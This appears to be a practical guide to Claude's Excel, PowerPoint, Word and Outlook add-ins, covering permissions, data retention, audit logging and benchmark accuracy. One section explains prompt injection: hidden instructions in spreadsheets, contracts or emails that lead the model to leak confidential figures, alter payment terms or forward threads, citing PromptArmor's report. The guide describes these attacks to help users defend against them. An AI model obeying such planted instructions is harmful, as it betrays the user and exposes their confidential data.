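- Claude can't edit the numbers inside a picture of a chart. Someone has to replace the picture.
- In tracked changes mode, $1,377m stays in the memo as a deletion until someone accepts the change.
- Comments may still quote the old figure, as may headers, captions and the file's name.
- Claude can't reach closed files, so an older copy of the deck keeps its old numbers. PDFs and emails that people have already sent don't change either.

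The new figure can also cause layout faults if it is longer than the old one. For example, "$1,205m" may not fit a box or table column that held "$985m". Anthropic's procedure therefore ends with a visual check of every edited slide.

### When an Excel link is the better choice

Office has its own way to keep a chart linked to a workbook. According to Microsoft's *Import an Excel chart into another app*, the user copies the chart in Excel and pastes it into PowerPoint or Word with "Use Destination Theme & Link Data", and changes to the source data then appear in the pasted chart. Users can refresh linked data in PowerPoint by right-clicking it and selecting Update Link, according to Microsoft's *Insert and update Excel data in PowerPoint*. Data pasted without a link does not update automatically.

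Anthropic describes Claude's charts as native and editable but doesn't say that they link to the source workbook, so it is safer to assume that each chart has its own copy of the data. A chart that changes every month is therefore better linked to the workbook, and Claude can write the text around it.

Links can also fail. *Linked chart in PowerPoint to Excel doesn't update after closing and opening* (Anonymous, 2022) describes charts on SharePoint that stopped updating after the user closed and reopened the files, although they still opened the correct workbook. Embedding a table instead of linking it puts a copy of Excel data in the file, so Microsoft warns that it may give people more access to the workbook than the user intended.

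Even a working link updates only the data it covers. It would correct the valuation chart but not the sentence about the generous offer, so someone still needs to read the text, or ask Claude to check it, whenever the valuation changes.

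## Handling email and meetings in Outlook

In Outlook, Claude can draft the email that accompanies a deck or memo, find earlier correspondence about it and set up a meeting to discuss it. Claude leaves replies and invitations unsent in Outlook's own compose window or appointment form.

### Two routes to the mailbox

Claude reads the email or event on the screen through Office.js. It uses Microsoft Graph for everything else: retrieving whole threads, searching, looking up free times, and moving or flagging messages. According to Anthropic, the add-in makes its Graph requests from the user's own computer and never sends Anthropic the token that opens the mailbox. But if the user signs in with a Claude account, the emails Claude reads go to Anthropic as part of the prompt.

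The Graph permissions cover the user's whole mailbox, so an administrator who reads only the store listing, Anthropic's *Claude for Outlook*, will underestimate what Claude can reach. A notice in the listing describes the add-in as able to read and change only the active message. That fits Microsoft's separate Office.js permissions, which include a level that covers only the email or event the user is viewing or writing.

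Without the Graph permissions, Claude can't retrieve the rest of a thread, so its summary will cover only the open email and any earlier messages quoted in it.

### What the four permissions allow

| Permission | What it allows | Why the add-in needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadWrite | Creating, reading, updating and deleting email, but not sending it | Sorting, searching, reading threads, moving and flagging |
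| Calendars.Read | Reading calendars and events | Finding free times and preparing for meetings |
| User.Read | Signing in and reading the user's profile | Identifying the user |
| offline_access | Keeping the access above while the user isn't using the app | Keeping the connection to the mailbox |

The descriptions of the two calendar and profile permissions are based on Anthropic's, and those of the other two on Microsoft's. Requesting offline_access adds no further permissions, though the name may worry an administrator. Microsoft's standard sign-in library requests it by default.

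Sending email requires a separate permission, Mail.Send, which the add-in doesn't request. However, Mail.ReadWrite lets an app delete email and, for now, rewrite email that has already arrived. From 31 December, an app will need a higher permission to change the subject, body or recipients of anything except a draft, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). Claude's drafts should work as before.

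Because Calendars.Read doesn't allow changes, Claude can't accept or decline a meeting through Graph. In May, Anthropic gave "Accept the 3pm and decline the conflicting 3:30" as a sample request, but the December documentation doesn't include it, so users will probably have to respond to invitations themselves. The May list of permissions also included People.Read, which Anthropic had dropped by mid-July. Organisations that gave consent early in the beta may still find People.Read among the add-in's permissions and can probably remove it.

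### Sorting unread mail

When the user asks "What needs me?", Claude reads the unread emails and their attachments and sorts them into three groups. For emails that need the user, Claude gives a one-line reason. For emails it can handle, such as short acknowledgements, it proposes an action. The rest are noise, which the user can archive in one selection.

During the beta, Claude automatically drafted replies to the emails it could handle. It now drafts them only when the user asks, for example with "Draft replies for everything you can handle." This lets the user correct the sorting first.

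### Drafting replies and the writing-style guide

Claude can draft an email from a short instruction, such as "Reply to this and agree to the extension, push back on the fee." It can write a reply, a reply to everyone or a forward, and it warns the user before adding anyone who wasn't on the thread.

Claude can also imitate the user's writing, but only if the user agrees during setup or selects "Learn my writing style" in Settings. It then reads recent sent mail once and writes a style guide that covers, for example, sentence length and formality. The user can edit the guide in Settings or tell Claude in the chat how drafts should sound. Claude shows any change on a card and saves it only if the user allows it.

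The guide is worth reading before use, since someone who writes two-word replies to colleagues and formal letters to clients may need to add separate instructions for each. Signing out of Claude in Outlook or clearing the chat history deletes the guide, so a user who has edited it by hand should keep a copy elsewhere.

Claude usually ends a draft with the sign-off in the guide. If there is no guide, it adds a short closing and the user's first name, even when Outlook will add a signature below. Users who see their name twice can tell Claude to leave out the closing.

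One customer quoted in Anthropic's May announcement described assistants drafting email in an executive's voice. The add-in doesn't support mailboxes that people open as a delegate, so an assistant can't use it in the executive's mailbox. The assistant could draft the text from their own mailbox, using a guide to the executive's style.

### Summarising threads and reading attachments

To summarize a long thread, Claude reads every reply and forward, then lists what people have decided, what is still open and who has to do what. Each claim has a citation that opens the email it came from. The summary can't include a decision made by phone, and it may miss one in a separate email thread.

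Claude reads .docx and .xlsx attachments on the open email without the user opening them. For other common formats, the user has to do more:

- **PDF:** Save the file and upload it in the Claude panel.
- **PowerPoint:** Open the deck in PowerPoint and use cross-app mode, which lets Claude use the email thread as context.

In May, Anthropic's help article listed PDF and PowerPoint files among the attachments Claude could read directly, but the mid-July documentation did not. Older guides may therefore list file types that Claude can't read directly. This matters for invoices and signed contracts, which often arrive as PDFs.

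### Searching the mailbox

Claude searches by keyword, using words it picks from the request, although in July Anthropic still described the search as working by topic and "not only by keywords". Someone who asks about the "liability cap" may therefore miss an email that calls it the "limit on damages". Adding the sender's name, a rough date and other likely words should help. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the email doesn't exist. When Claude does find something, the user can open the original from the citation.

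### Finding a time and preparing for a meeting

To find a meeting time, Claude looks up when people are free, keeps to working hours and drafts the invitation with attendees, a subject and an agenda. It can check only calendars the user can see, which often excludes those of people at other companies, so the time it picks may not suit a client.

Microsoft says the underlying lookup returns the start, end and status of each event, and the remaining time is assumed to be free. So a colleague who doesn't put appointments in Outlook will look available all day.

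Claude can make a meeting repeat if the organiser opens it for editing and asks. Claude shows the pattern, dates, time and time zone, and waits for approval. The organiser then has to save or send the meeting in Outlook. Claude can't create all-day events.

A request such as "Prep me for my 2pm" produces a one-page brief from the last thread with each attendee and any attached documents. If the user's latest exchange with a supplier was about parking, the brief could leave out last month's price dispute. Naming the subject is safer, as in "Prep me for my 2pm, and include the earlier emails about the price increase."

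### Mailboxes the add-in doesn't support

The add-in works only in the user's own Exchange Online mailbox, although the May help article said Claude could also read shared ones.

According to Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365*, Claude can also use the Microsoft 365 connector to search shared mailboxes that the user can already open in Outlook. People on the Free plan or an individual paid plan can connect a personal Outlook.com or Hotmail account too. With a personal account, Claude can't check other people's availability because Microsoft doesn't support it.

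### When Claude asks before reading more mail

| What Claude wants to do | Does it ask first? |
|---|---|
| Read the open conversation or emails the user has selected | No |
| List up to 25 emails from the user's folders in one step | No |
| Open an email it has already found | No |
| List more than 25 emails from the user's folders in one step | Yes |
| Search by keyword or date | Yes |

A step is one piece of code that Claude runs, and a single request can take several. The add-in shows an approval card if Claude lists the 60 newest emails in one step, but not if it lists them in three steps of 25, 25 and 10.

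Anthropic doesn't explain why the limit applies to each step. One likely reason is that Claude chooses each step after seeing the last result, so the number of emails a request will involve isn't known at the start. The add-in can check each piece of code as it runs. Because the limit doesn't cap the total, Claude may have read many emails even if no card appeared. A user who wants Claude to read three particular emails can select those three and say so in the request.

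The approval card has a button labelled "Always allow mailbox search". Selecting it turns on a switch of the same name in Settings, and Claude stops asking on that device before searches and long lists. While the switch is on, Claude can also look up related messages when the user opens an email. It finds up to five other emails that involve or mention the sender, and reads their subject, sender, date and a short preview. If the user wrote the open email, Claude looks up the first other recipient instead. Turning the switch off stops these lookups and brings the approval cards back.

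### How Claude can still send email

"Always allow mailbox search" doesn't apply to connectors, which have their own approvals and can send email, messages and invitations. In the add-in, Claude needs the user's approval for every email it sends through the Microsoft 365 connector. It may send through another connector without asking once the user has selected "Always allow" for that connector.

The rules are looser when someone uses the Microsoft 365 connector in Claude's own app. On the Free plan and the individual paid plans, users can choose "Always allow" for sending email. In the app's "Automatically approve" mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

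According to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, most Team and Enterprise organisations that added the connector before 9 November have a limit on 11 tools, including those that send email and change calendar events. Members must approve each use in the app unless an administrator has already lifted the limit. Anthropic will remove the limit on or after 9 December. Any of the 11 tools that an administrator hasn't set individually will then need approval by default, but administrators will be able to let members choose "Always allow".

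On the same date, write tools that were off by default will turn on and require approval. An administrator can stop all email from leaving through the connector by setting the tools for sending email, forwarding email and sending drafts to Blocked.

When Claude creates or changes a calendar event through the connector, Microsoft 365 notifies the attendees automatically, so there is no draft invitation to review first. The connector also rejects attachments, so Claude can't use it to send the finished deck.

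### Sorting an inbox of 40 emails

Suppose the customer and supplier from the earlier contract example are still negotiating the liability cap. The customer's contract manager returns from a day off to 40 unread emails and asks, "What needs me?" Claude lists 25 emails in one step and 15 in the next, so no approval card appears. It then sorts them:

| Group | Emails | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the manager | 9 | Questions from colleagues and the supplier |
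| Claude can handle | 11 | Messages that need a short acknowledgement |
| Noise | 20 | 12 newsletters and 8 calendar responses |

The manager should first compare the total with Outlook's unread count. If Claude had stopped after its first step, the groups would contain only 25 emails.

The noise group can contain a request. One of the eight calendar responses is from the supplier's lawyer, who declined a call and added, "Please send your insurance certificate by Wednesday." If the manager archives all 20 emails at once, the request leaves the inbox with them. Before archiving, the manager should skim the senders and subjects and ask Claude, "List every email in the noise group that contains a question, a deadline or a personal note."

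A request can also be in an attachment. One of the 11 emails Claude can handle contains only "Please see attached" and a PDF. Claude proposes replying "Thanks, received", but it probably hasn't read the PDF, which gives the customer ten days to object to a price increase. The manager should open every PDF before accepting how Claude sorted the email.

A correct reply can still go to the wrong person. The manager opens a thread that includes the supplier's lawyer and Priya, the customer's finance director, then types, "Tell Priya we could accept nine months if they refuse 12." If Claude drafts a reply to everyone, the supplier will learn the customer's fallback position. Claude's warning about new recipients won't help, because the lawyer is already on the thread, and the add-in doesn't check the message when the manager clicks Send. The manager has to read the To and Cc lines, and it would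 be safer to write to Priya in a new email.

The most expensive mistake could come from the summary of the negotiation. Claude reports that the supplier has agreed to a cap of 12 months' fees and cites an email, but the email reads, "We can agree to 12 months if you sign by Friday." If the manager misses the deadline, the supplier may go back to six months, which would leave the cap at $120,000 instead of $240,000.

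The manager can open the citation to see the condition, but a later email could have changed the offer. The manager should read the rest of the thread from that point, or ask Claude, "Quote the sentence where the supplier agrees, and list every condition and every later message that changes the agreement."

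## Protecting confidential data and guarding against hidden instructions

When Claude summarises a contract negotiation, the add-in sends the text of the emails to a server, and copies remain there and on the user's computer. Files and emails from other people are also a risk, because they can contain hidden instructions to Claude.

### How long each copy lasts

For someone who signs in with a Claude account, one conversation can leave several copies.

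| Copy | When it disappears |
|---|---|
| Chat history on the computer | When the user deletes it, when newer chats push it past the 50 that each app keeps, or when someone wipes the computer |
| Anthropic's servers, normally | Within 30 days of Anthropic receiving or generating the text |
| Anthropic's servers, if a safety system flags the chat as breaking the Usage Policy | After up to two years, or seven for the safety scores |
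| Anthropic's servers, if the user sends feedback on it | After five years |
| The organisation's own activity log | When the organisation deletes it |

The longer periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, which also allows for legal duties and separate customer agreements. Clearing the chat history affects only the data in the first row. If a lawyer asks Claude about a contract on 3 December and selects "Delete all" the next day, Anthropic may still have the text until 2 January.

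Rating an answer about a confidential contract could extend the time Anthropic keeps its copy from 30 days to five years. If the answer is faulty, it is safer to reproduce the fault in a file with invented data and rate the new answer.

Anthropic states the 30-day rule for every paid plan, but its list of exceptions covers only commercial products. *How long do you store my data?* applies to Pro and Max, and has separate terms for people who let Anthropic use their chats to improve Claude. Anyone who opens an employer's file with a personal plan should first check whether the employer allows it and whether their settings let Anthropic use their chats this way.

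The retention period an Enterprise customer sets for Claude's own app doesn't apply to the add-ins. In that app, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. A company that must keep business records for years therefore can't rely on Anthropic's copy of an add-in conversation, and one that must delete data sooner can't shorten the 30 days. Administrators also can't set an expiry date for the history on people's computers.

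### Signing out, sharing a computer and sending a file

The add-in stores sign-in credentials unencrypted beside the chat history. According to Anthropic, another standard account on the same computer can't read them, but an administrator account can. Disk encryption protects them if someone steals the laptop while it is off. People who share a computer need separate operating system accounts, because otherwise they also share uploaded Skills and connector registrations.

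Signing out permanently deletes Outlook conversations but leaves Excel, PowerPoint and Word conversations in place. Signing out from Excel also deletes the Outlook conversations if the two apps share storage. Before handing on a laptop, the user should therefore save any transcripts they need, select "Delete all" in each app and then sign out of each one.

Signing out also deletes the connectors' access tokens from that storage but doesn't cancel them at the services that issued them. If someone may have copied the tokens, the user should also revoke Claude's access in those services.

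The Office file itself stores little beyond the random identifier that lets the add-in recognise it and a setting that opens the Claude panel with the document. The setting works only for people who already have the add-in, whether it was deployed centrally or installed manually.

### Usage data and error reports

The add-in also sends data on which features people use and how often errors occur, among other things. Until 23 September 2026, Anthropic sent usage events to Segment, an outside analytics company, including the text of rating comments and any job role the user had typed. Usage events now stay with Anthropic, while error reports and session counts go to Sentry, an error-tracking service.

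An organisation that uses Claude accounts can turn off third-party analytics in its Claude settings. This stops the usage events and error reports but not the session counts, which can include an account ID. On a third-party platform, no add-in setting stops either kind of report, although the organisation can block Sentry's address on its network. Anthropic says the operational data from these deployments doesn't include prompts or replies.

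### Zero retention and the newest models

Some organisations that use Claude through a cloud service have zero data retention, meaning nobody keeps the prompts and replies afterwards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* makes an exception for Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5. Since 9 June 2026, prompts and replies for these models have been stored for 30 days on every platform. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored text stays with the cloud provider.

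Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. The company says its staff can't read the stored text by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and that a tamper-proof log records each access.

A company with zero data retention has to turn retention on before it can offer one of these models. The person choosing models for the add-in's menu should therefore consult whoever promised clients that nobody would store their data.

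### What an organisation can record, by plan

| | Pro and Max | Team | Enterprise | Third-party platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity export through OpenTelemetry | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daily usage figures through the Analytics API | No | No | Yes | No |
| Spend report | No | Yes | Yes | Provider's billing records |
| Conversations through the Compliance API | No | No | Yes, once enabled | Provider's or gateway's logs |
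| Blocking by sensitivity label | No | No | Yes | Through the add-in's configuration |

Of these, OpenTelemetry gives the most detailed record of what Claude did in a file. The organisation runs the server that receives the records, called a collector, and decides how long to keep them. The collector needs the same protection as the files, because the records contain prompts and document content. With Outlook, they can also include other people's emails, names and meeting titles.

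The Analytics API supplies counts, such as how many messages each person sent and in how many sessions people used a particular connector in each Office app. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Analytics API reference guide* says that Monday's figures are calculated on Tuesday and released on Friday, which is too late for alerts. The spend report has one row for each combination of person, product and model, and it groups the Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins together as "Office Agents". Neither source shows what Claude read or changed.

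The Compliance API lets other companies' security software retrieve content from Claude Enterprise. Cloud Wars says it covers chats, uploaded files, projects, sign-ins and administrators' actions, and that 28 software companies support it. The API now also includes add-in sessions, with no extra setup. Anthropic added these later, so older reports say they are missing. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Claude Now Connects Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint Workflows* reported this in March, and Pluto Security quoted Anthropic to the same effect after the May release.

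Claude's Enterprise audit logs still don't include add-in activity, so an investigator who searches only those logs will find no record of someone using Claude in Excel. The 30-day deletion probably limits the Compliance API too, so an organisation that may need conversations later should copy them regularly.

Microsoft has a connector between Claude and Purview, its suite of data protection tools. Microsoft says the connector is in preview and supports auditing and an overview of how people use AI, but not data loss prevention, sensitivity labels or eDiscovery (the search for evidence in legal cases). The Purview dashboard helps people notice a leak afterwards, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending a file. calebamcdowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* describes meetings where somebody sees Claude on the dashboard and wrongly declares the problem solved.

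### Whether security teams see "exactly what Claude does"

Anthropic said in its May announcement that Enterprise customers could export prompts, Claude's actions and references to the documents involved, and that this would let security teams "see exactly what Claude does across every app". The list of exported items is largely accurate, but Anthropic's December documentation shows that the quoted claim overstates what the standard export contains.

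| What an investigator may want to know | What the standard export contains |
|---|---|
| What the user asked | The prompt, up to 4,000 characters |
| Which file was open | The document's address |
| What Claude read or tried to change | Each tool's input and output, up to 4,000 characters each |
| What Claude replied | Nothing |
| What Claude asked the user to clarify, and the answer | Nothing, if Claude offered answer choices |
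| Which connector tool Claude used | Only the general name "mcp_tool" |
| Whether the user approved an edit | Whether approval was necessary when the tool started, and usually whether the user refused |
| Who the user was | Email address with a Claude account; usually nothing on a third-party platform |

The missing replies matter most when Claude gives bad advice without editing anything. Suppose Claude tells a manager that a contract has no liability cap, and the manager signs it. The export would contain the question and perhaps the passages Claude read, but not the wrong answer. Enterprise customers may be able to get the replies through the Compliance API, since it includes conversation content.

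An earlier version of Anthropic's *Security, admin auditability, and analytics* documentation described the export as including "prompt and response content". A company that based its monitoring policy on that version may wrongly believe that its export includes Claude's replies. In Claude for Government, administrators can choose to include them.

The character limit can leave part of an edit out of the record. If Claude writes a 10,000-character script to restructure a workbook, the record normally ends after the first 4,000 characters. An Anthropic configuration key can raise the limit to as much as 32,000, but many logging systems shorten or discard long values themselves.

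The records can also overstate what happened, because the add-in logs a tool's input when the tool starts. They can include a draft email that nobody sent or an edit that the user refused. An analyst should check whether a logged call succeeded before treating it as a change to the file.

The export can fail without anyone noticing. The records go straight from each user's panel to the collector, and many hosted logging services don't accept data sent from a browser. If the administrator leaves "https://" out of the collector's address, the add-in rejects it and sends no activity records, without showing the user a message. A good test after setup is to send a harmless prompt with a unique phrase from each Office app and search the log for it.

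On a third-party platform, the organisation can attach its own user or team label to each record. Without that label, the security team may know that someone asked Claude about a merger but not know who it was.

### Blocking files by sensitivity label

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that Microsoft Purview attaches to a file or email. If an Enterprise customer blocks a label, Claude won't work on open files with that label, and the add-in won't upload attachments with it. Claude also won't work on a file whose label it can't read.

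The same caution can make Outlook look broken. Until an administrator has consented to mailbox access, users see "Can't check this email's label" on email they receive. Some Outlook versions can't run the check, so their users have to update or switch to Outlook on the web.

Anthropic's Word documentation still calls the feature a beta, although it became generally available in December. The blocking depends on people labelling their files correctly. It doesn't cover personal Claude accounts, so the organisation needs a separate rule for those.

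Organisations on third-party platforms can write their own label rules in the add-in's configuration. They can turn off a single feature, such as web search, for files with a certain label. Anthropic advises them to identify labels by ID, because some versions of Office save only the ID in the file. Each sublabel needs its own entry.

### Why hidden instructions are hard to rule out

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a file, email or web page to make an AI act against its user's wishes. A person may not notice instructions in a comment, a footer or a cell whose text blends into the background, but Claude reads them along with everything else.

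Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart, so a database can store a customer comment that reads "delete all records" without deleting anything. A language model, however, receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the file as one long text. Developers can mark where each part comes from and train the model to give the user's request priority, but the model still has to work out from the text which instructions to follow.

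Telling Claude to ignore every instruction in a file would break useful features. When a user asks Claude to work through the comments in a contract, Claude is supposed to carry out the requests in them. A template may contain "insert the client's name here", and the sender of an email may ask for an insurance certificate. A malicious instruction can look like these legitimate ones and differ only in its purpose.

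Stealing data this way requires an instruction that Claude reads, confidential data that Claude can reach and a way to send the data out. The add-ins can bring all three together. The instruction might be in a supplier's spreadsheet and the data in the user's own workbook, while a connector, a web search or a formula that loads something from the internet could send the data out. The theft fails if the user removes any of the three requirements.

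A hidden instruction can alter a payment term or a revenue figure in any document that Claude can edit, even if every connector is disconnected. This is one reason to leave "Ask before edits" on and to use tracked changes in Word when a document comes from someone else.

Anthropic reports that its testing of the Excel add-in found ways to make Claude extract sensitive information, modify critical data or perform destructive actions if nobody checks what it does. It also warns that Claude in Word could include sensitive text from the document in a web search. For Outlook, it gives the example of a routine email containing a hidden instruction for Claude to forward a thread.

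Anthropic tells people to use Claude for Word only with trusted documents and names files from the other party in a deal as a risk, but it also recommends the add-in for reviewing the other party's changes to a contract. Lawyers will do this despite the warning because it is one of the add-in's most useful features. It is reasonable if the user treats the contract as untrusted and takes the precautions below.

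In November 2025, PromptArmor's *CellShock* reported that hidden instructions in outside data could make the beta Excel add-in leak confidential figures. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning before risky edits, but the warning didn't always appear when PromptArmor tested again.

### What a resistance figure would mean

Anthropic's warnings for the add-ins don't include success rates for such attacks. PromptArmor found Claude Opus 4.5 much more resistant than Sonnet 4.5 but gave no success rates, and newer models have since replaced both. Users can look for figures on the model selected in the panel in Anthropic's system cards, which report safety tests of its models.

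A low success rate for a single attack can still mean a serious risk for a company that receives thousands of outside emails a day. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Attack success rates also depend on what the test measured. An attacker who can see each failure and try again will succeed more often than a fixed list of old attacks. Testing the model alone leaves out the add-in's confirmations, which could make the product safer. Tests in a web browser may not include hidden cells or tracked changes. No attack success rate above zero would justify letting Claude act unsupervised on an outside file while it has access to confidential data.

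### Working safely with files from outside

Suppose an analyst wants to compare the growth rate in the confidential valuation workbook from the earlier example with industry figures from a website. The steps below suit this job, and most also apply to contracts and email.

1. **Sort files by where their contents came from.** The valuation is internal if colleagues typed everything in it. The industry spreadsheet is from outside, even if a trusted colleague forwarded it. An internal workbook becomes mixed when someone pastes a web table into it, and it then needs the same care as an outside file. Downloaded templates count as outside files as well.

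2. **Keep outside data away from the confidential workbook.** The analyst opens the industry spreadsheet on its own, closes the valuation and turns off cross-app mode, which could otherwise let one conversation reach both files. If only five growth rates matter, the analyst can type those five numbers into the valuation by hand and note the source. Copying the whole sheet could bring hidden text with it.

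The analyst should then start a new chat for the valuation. The old conversation still contains the outside text, and closing the spreadsheet doesn't remove it.

3. **Restrict Excel content that loads from the internet.** PromptArmor recommends that administrators do this for everyone in the organisation, including for linked data types, which fetch information from online services. Some finance teams need live share prices or exchange rates, so it makes sense to test the restriction with them first and allow only the sources they use.

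4. **Turn off connectors and web search that the task doesn't need.** Comparing growth rates doesn't require Slack or a mailbox. PromptArmor also recommends turning off web search in the add-in. An organisation on a third-party platform can disable the built-in search for everyone and offer a search tool on its own network instead, which keeps the queries on servers it controls.

5. **Read each confirmation as if someone else had written the request.** The analyst should check what Claude will change, whether anything will leave the computer, and whether the original request called for it. A request for a comparison table doesn't explain a message to an outside address or a change to Claude's saved instructions, which would affect later conversations too. If the card doesn't show enough to answer these questions, the analyst should decline.

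   Asking Claude whether the action is safe is a weak check, because the hidden text may also influence its answer.

6. **Report anything odd before cleaning up.** Warning signs include edits to unrelated cells, an unexpected connector request, or a reply that mentions instructions the user never gave. The analyst should stop Claude, disconnect the file from the network if possible, and download the transcript. Deleting the history would destroy evidence, and so would signing out if the problem arose in Outlook.

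The report should include the time, the file and where its contents came from. The security team can then look for the session in the activity log and save the conversation through the Compliance API before Anthropic deletes it. If data may have left the company, the team should assume it is still exposed even if the edit was undone.

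## How accurate the work is and how to check it

In public tests from 2026, Claude got most cells of a professional financial model right, but it seldom finished a long model without a mistake. People also make mistakes in spreadsheets and overlook many of them when they check. Nearly all of the evidence on Claude's accuracy is about Excel. The evidence for slides and documents is little more than small hands-on trials, such as those by SlideModel and LLRX, which give no general error rate.

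### Tests of Claude models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Most spreadsheet benchmarks test a Claude model in software that the testers chose, not in the add-in, so the add-in may do better or worse than the scores indicate.

AI agents can now complete most short spreadsheet requests correctly. *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) contains 912 questions from Excel forums, such as how to extract part of the text in each cell of a column. In July, *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reported that an agent from the software company GRID, running on Claude Sonnet 5, scored 91.25% on a verified set of 400 tasks.

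Longer jobs are much harder. For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), finance professionals prepared 321 tasks, mostly from company filings and financial reports. The average workbook has about 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 594 cells. Claude Opus 4.6 came first of the eight models tested, with these results:

| Task | Cells needing a change that ended up right | Workbooks with every cell right |
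|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 92% | 53% |
| Financial modelling | 90% | 34% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50% | 12% |

In financial modelling, Claude got nine in ten cells right but only one in three workbooks. Its overall score, which includes some chart tasks, was 34.9%, against 26.8% for GPT-5.2 and 23.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scoring may be a little harsh, because it can reject a good solution that differs from the expert's. Two reviewers solved each task before the researchers accepted it, but there is no human score to compare with Claude's. The results date from March, and newer models have replaced all three tested.

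The Excel Modeling Benchmark from Vals AI is a better guide to more recent AI models. Each task calls for a complete spreadsheet model of the kind junior bankers build, which Vals AI expects to take a human expert at least five hours. For each task, the AI fills in a template, which Vals AI compares cell by cell with an expert's version, and also builds a workbook from scratch, which earns partial credit for numbers, formulas and presentation.

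On 20 October, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (75.9%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (75.7%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (75.2%). OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 72.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, which users praised in the spring, scored 63.7%. The scores include partial credit, so 76.7% does not mean that three in four workbooks were correct.

When Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the numerical ones. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, but it still gives the wrong number if one of those cells is wrong, so reading the formulas is not enough to check a workbook. Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both buyout models and discounted cash flow valuations, where one mistake affects a long chain of calculations, compared with 87% on summaries of company data.

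Results can also vary between attempts. Artificial Analysis ran 80 analyst tasks five times on each model, and its scores appear to count only the tasks a model got right all five times. Claude Opus 5 led with 54%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 50% and Claude Fable 5 at 49%. A request that worked before can fail when repeated, so each new result needs checking.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the broadest comparison of AI's work with people's. It used tasks from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, and experts compared the AI's work with a professional's. By October 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals in quality. But the experts were choosing the better of two pieces of work, and the one they chose can still contain a wrong figure.

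### Trials of the add-in itself

The most detailed test of Claude for Excel is *MBABench-2.0*, published in October 2026. It has 101 tasks in which an AI builds a financial workbook from the inputs and instructions alone. The hardest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. *MBABench-2.0* tested 20 combinations of model and software, including Claude for Excel and two other Anthropic products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

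To pass a task, a workbook must have every answer right, and one task has 130 questions. It must also follow all but a few of the other 128 rules, such as stating units and keeping formulas readable. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. When only the answers counted, the best result was 59% for tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and 45% for the hardest group.

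The choice of product affected the workbook's quality more than the accuracy of its numbers. Fable 5.1's pass rate differed sharply between Claude for Excel and Claude Code, while numerical accuracy varied little across the commercial products. Workbooks from Anthropic's and OpenAI's Excel add-ins were harder to review than those the same models made in the companies' own apps. The add-in workbooks often lacked names for key inputs, sources for assumptions and notes explaining formulas. Users can ask for all three in their prompt.

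OpenAI and Anthropic supported the research. The researchers chose not to publish a human pass rate, because it would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work.

Claude for Excel does much better on easier tasks. In the earlier *MBABench* (2026), it was nearly perfect on tasks of medium difficulty or easier. It was stronger on standard financial models than on abstract mathematical or logic problems.

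*SpreadsheetBench 2* also reports a manual test of the add-in on 30 of its tasks, ten each for modelling, debugging and charts. The operators gave it only each task's instruction and file. Claude for Excel scored 15.4%, the best of four spreadsheet products, but none beat the leading models run in the researchers' own software. With so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be from about 7% to 32%. Some of the researchers work for Shortcut, which sells a rival product.

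Ankura ran one attempt per tool on each of three models. Shortcut (2026) published the scores, which put its own paid version first with 3.3, Claude for Excel second with 2.9 and Microsoft's Copilot third with 2.5. The page doesn't give the scale, and it ranks Shortcut's free version above ChatGPT despite a lower overall score (1.6 against 1.9). With only three attempts per tool, small differences in score mean little.

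The add-in built correct models for all five of Grossman and Hsu's problems, which were smaller and came with all the data. One of them, about a bid to build two walls, is a classic from research on human spreadsheet errors. It may have been in Claude's training data, since teachers use it widely. Grossman and Hsu therefore point to another problem, which they had never given to students and believe was new to AI, and Claude built a good model for that one too.

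On these results, Claude for Excel is reliable enough on short, well-specified jobs that checking is quick, but a long model probably contains at least one error that matters. The amount of detail in the request also had a big effect on performance in *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which used requests written at three levels of detail for 150 Excel tasks.

### What goes wrong

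The *MBABench-2.0* researchers looked for the cause of every failure on the numbers.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Technical or delivery failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
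| Building the model wrongly | 11% | Including 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

For the Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the failures. As models improve, clumsy formulas and broken cells become rarer, and more of the remaining mistakes are correct answers to a different question. In one task, seven of the AI agents gave a company's share capital balance, 933.6 million, instead of the cash movement, 26.4 million. The number was real and the formula worked, so nothing on the sheet would have looked wrong.

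In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 failed mostly because it hadn't inspected enough of the workbook or had changed the wrong cells. In one banking model, it wrote textbook formulas for measures such as book value per share, but the references didn't match the workbook's rows, and only 4.1% of the cells it had to fill were correct. If a workbook already has a correct example of the calculation, it helps to name that cell in the request and ask Claude to follow it.

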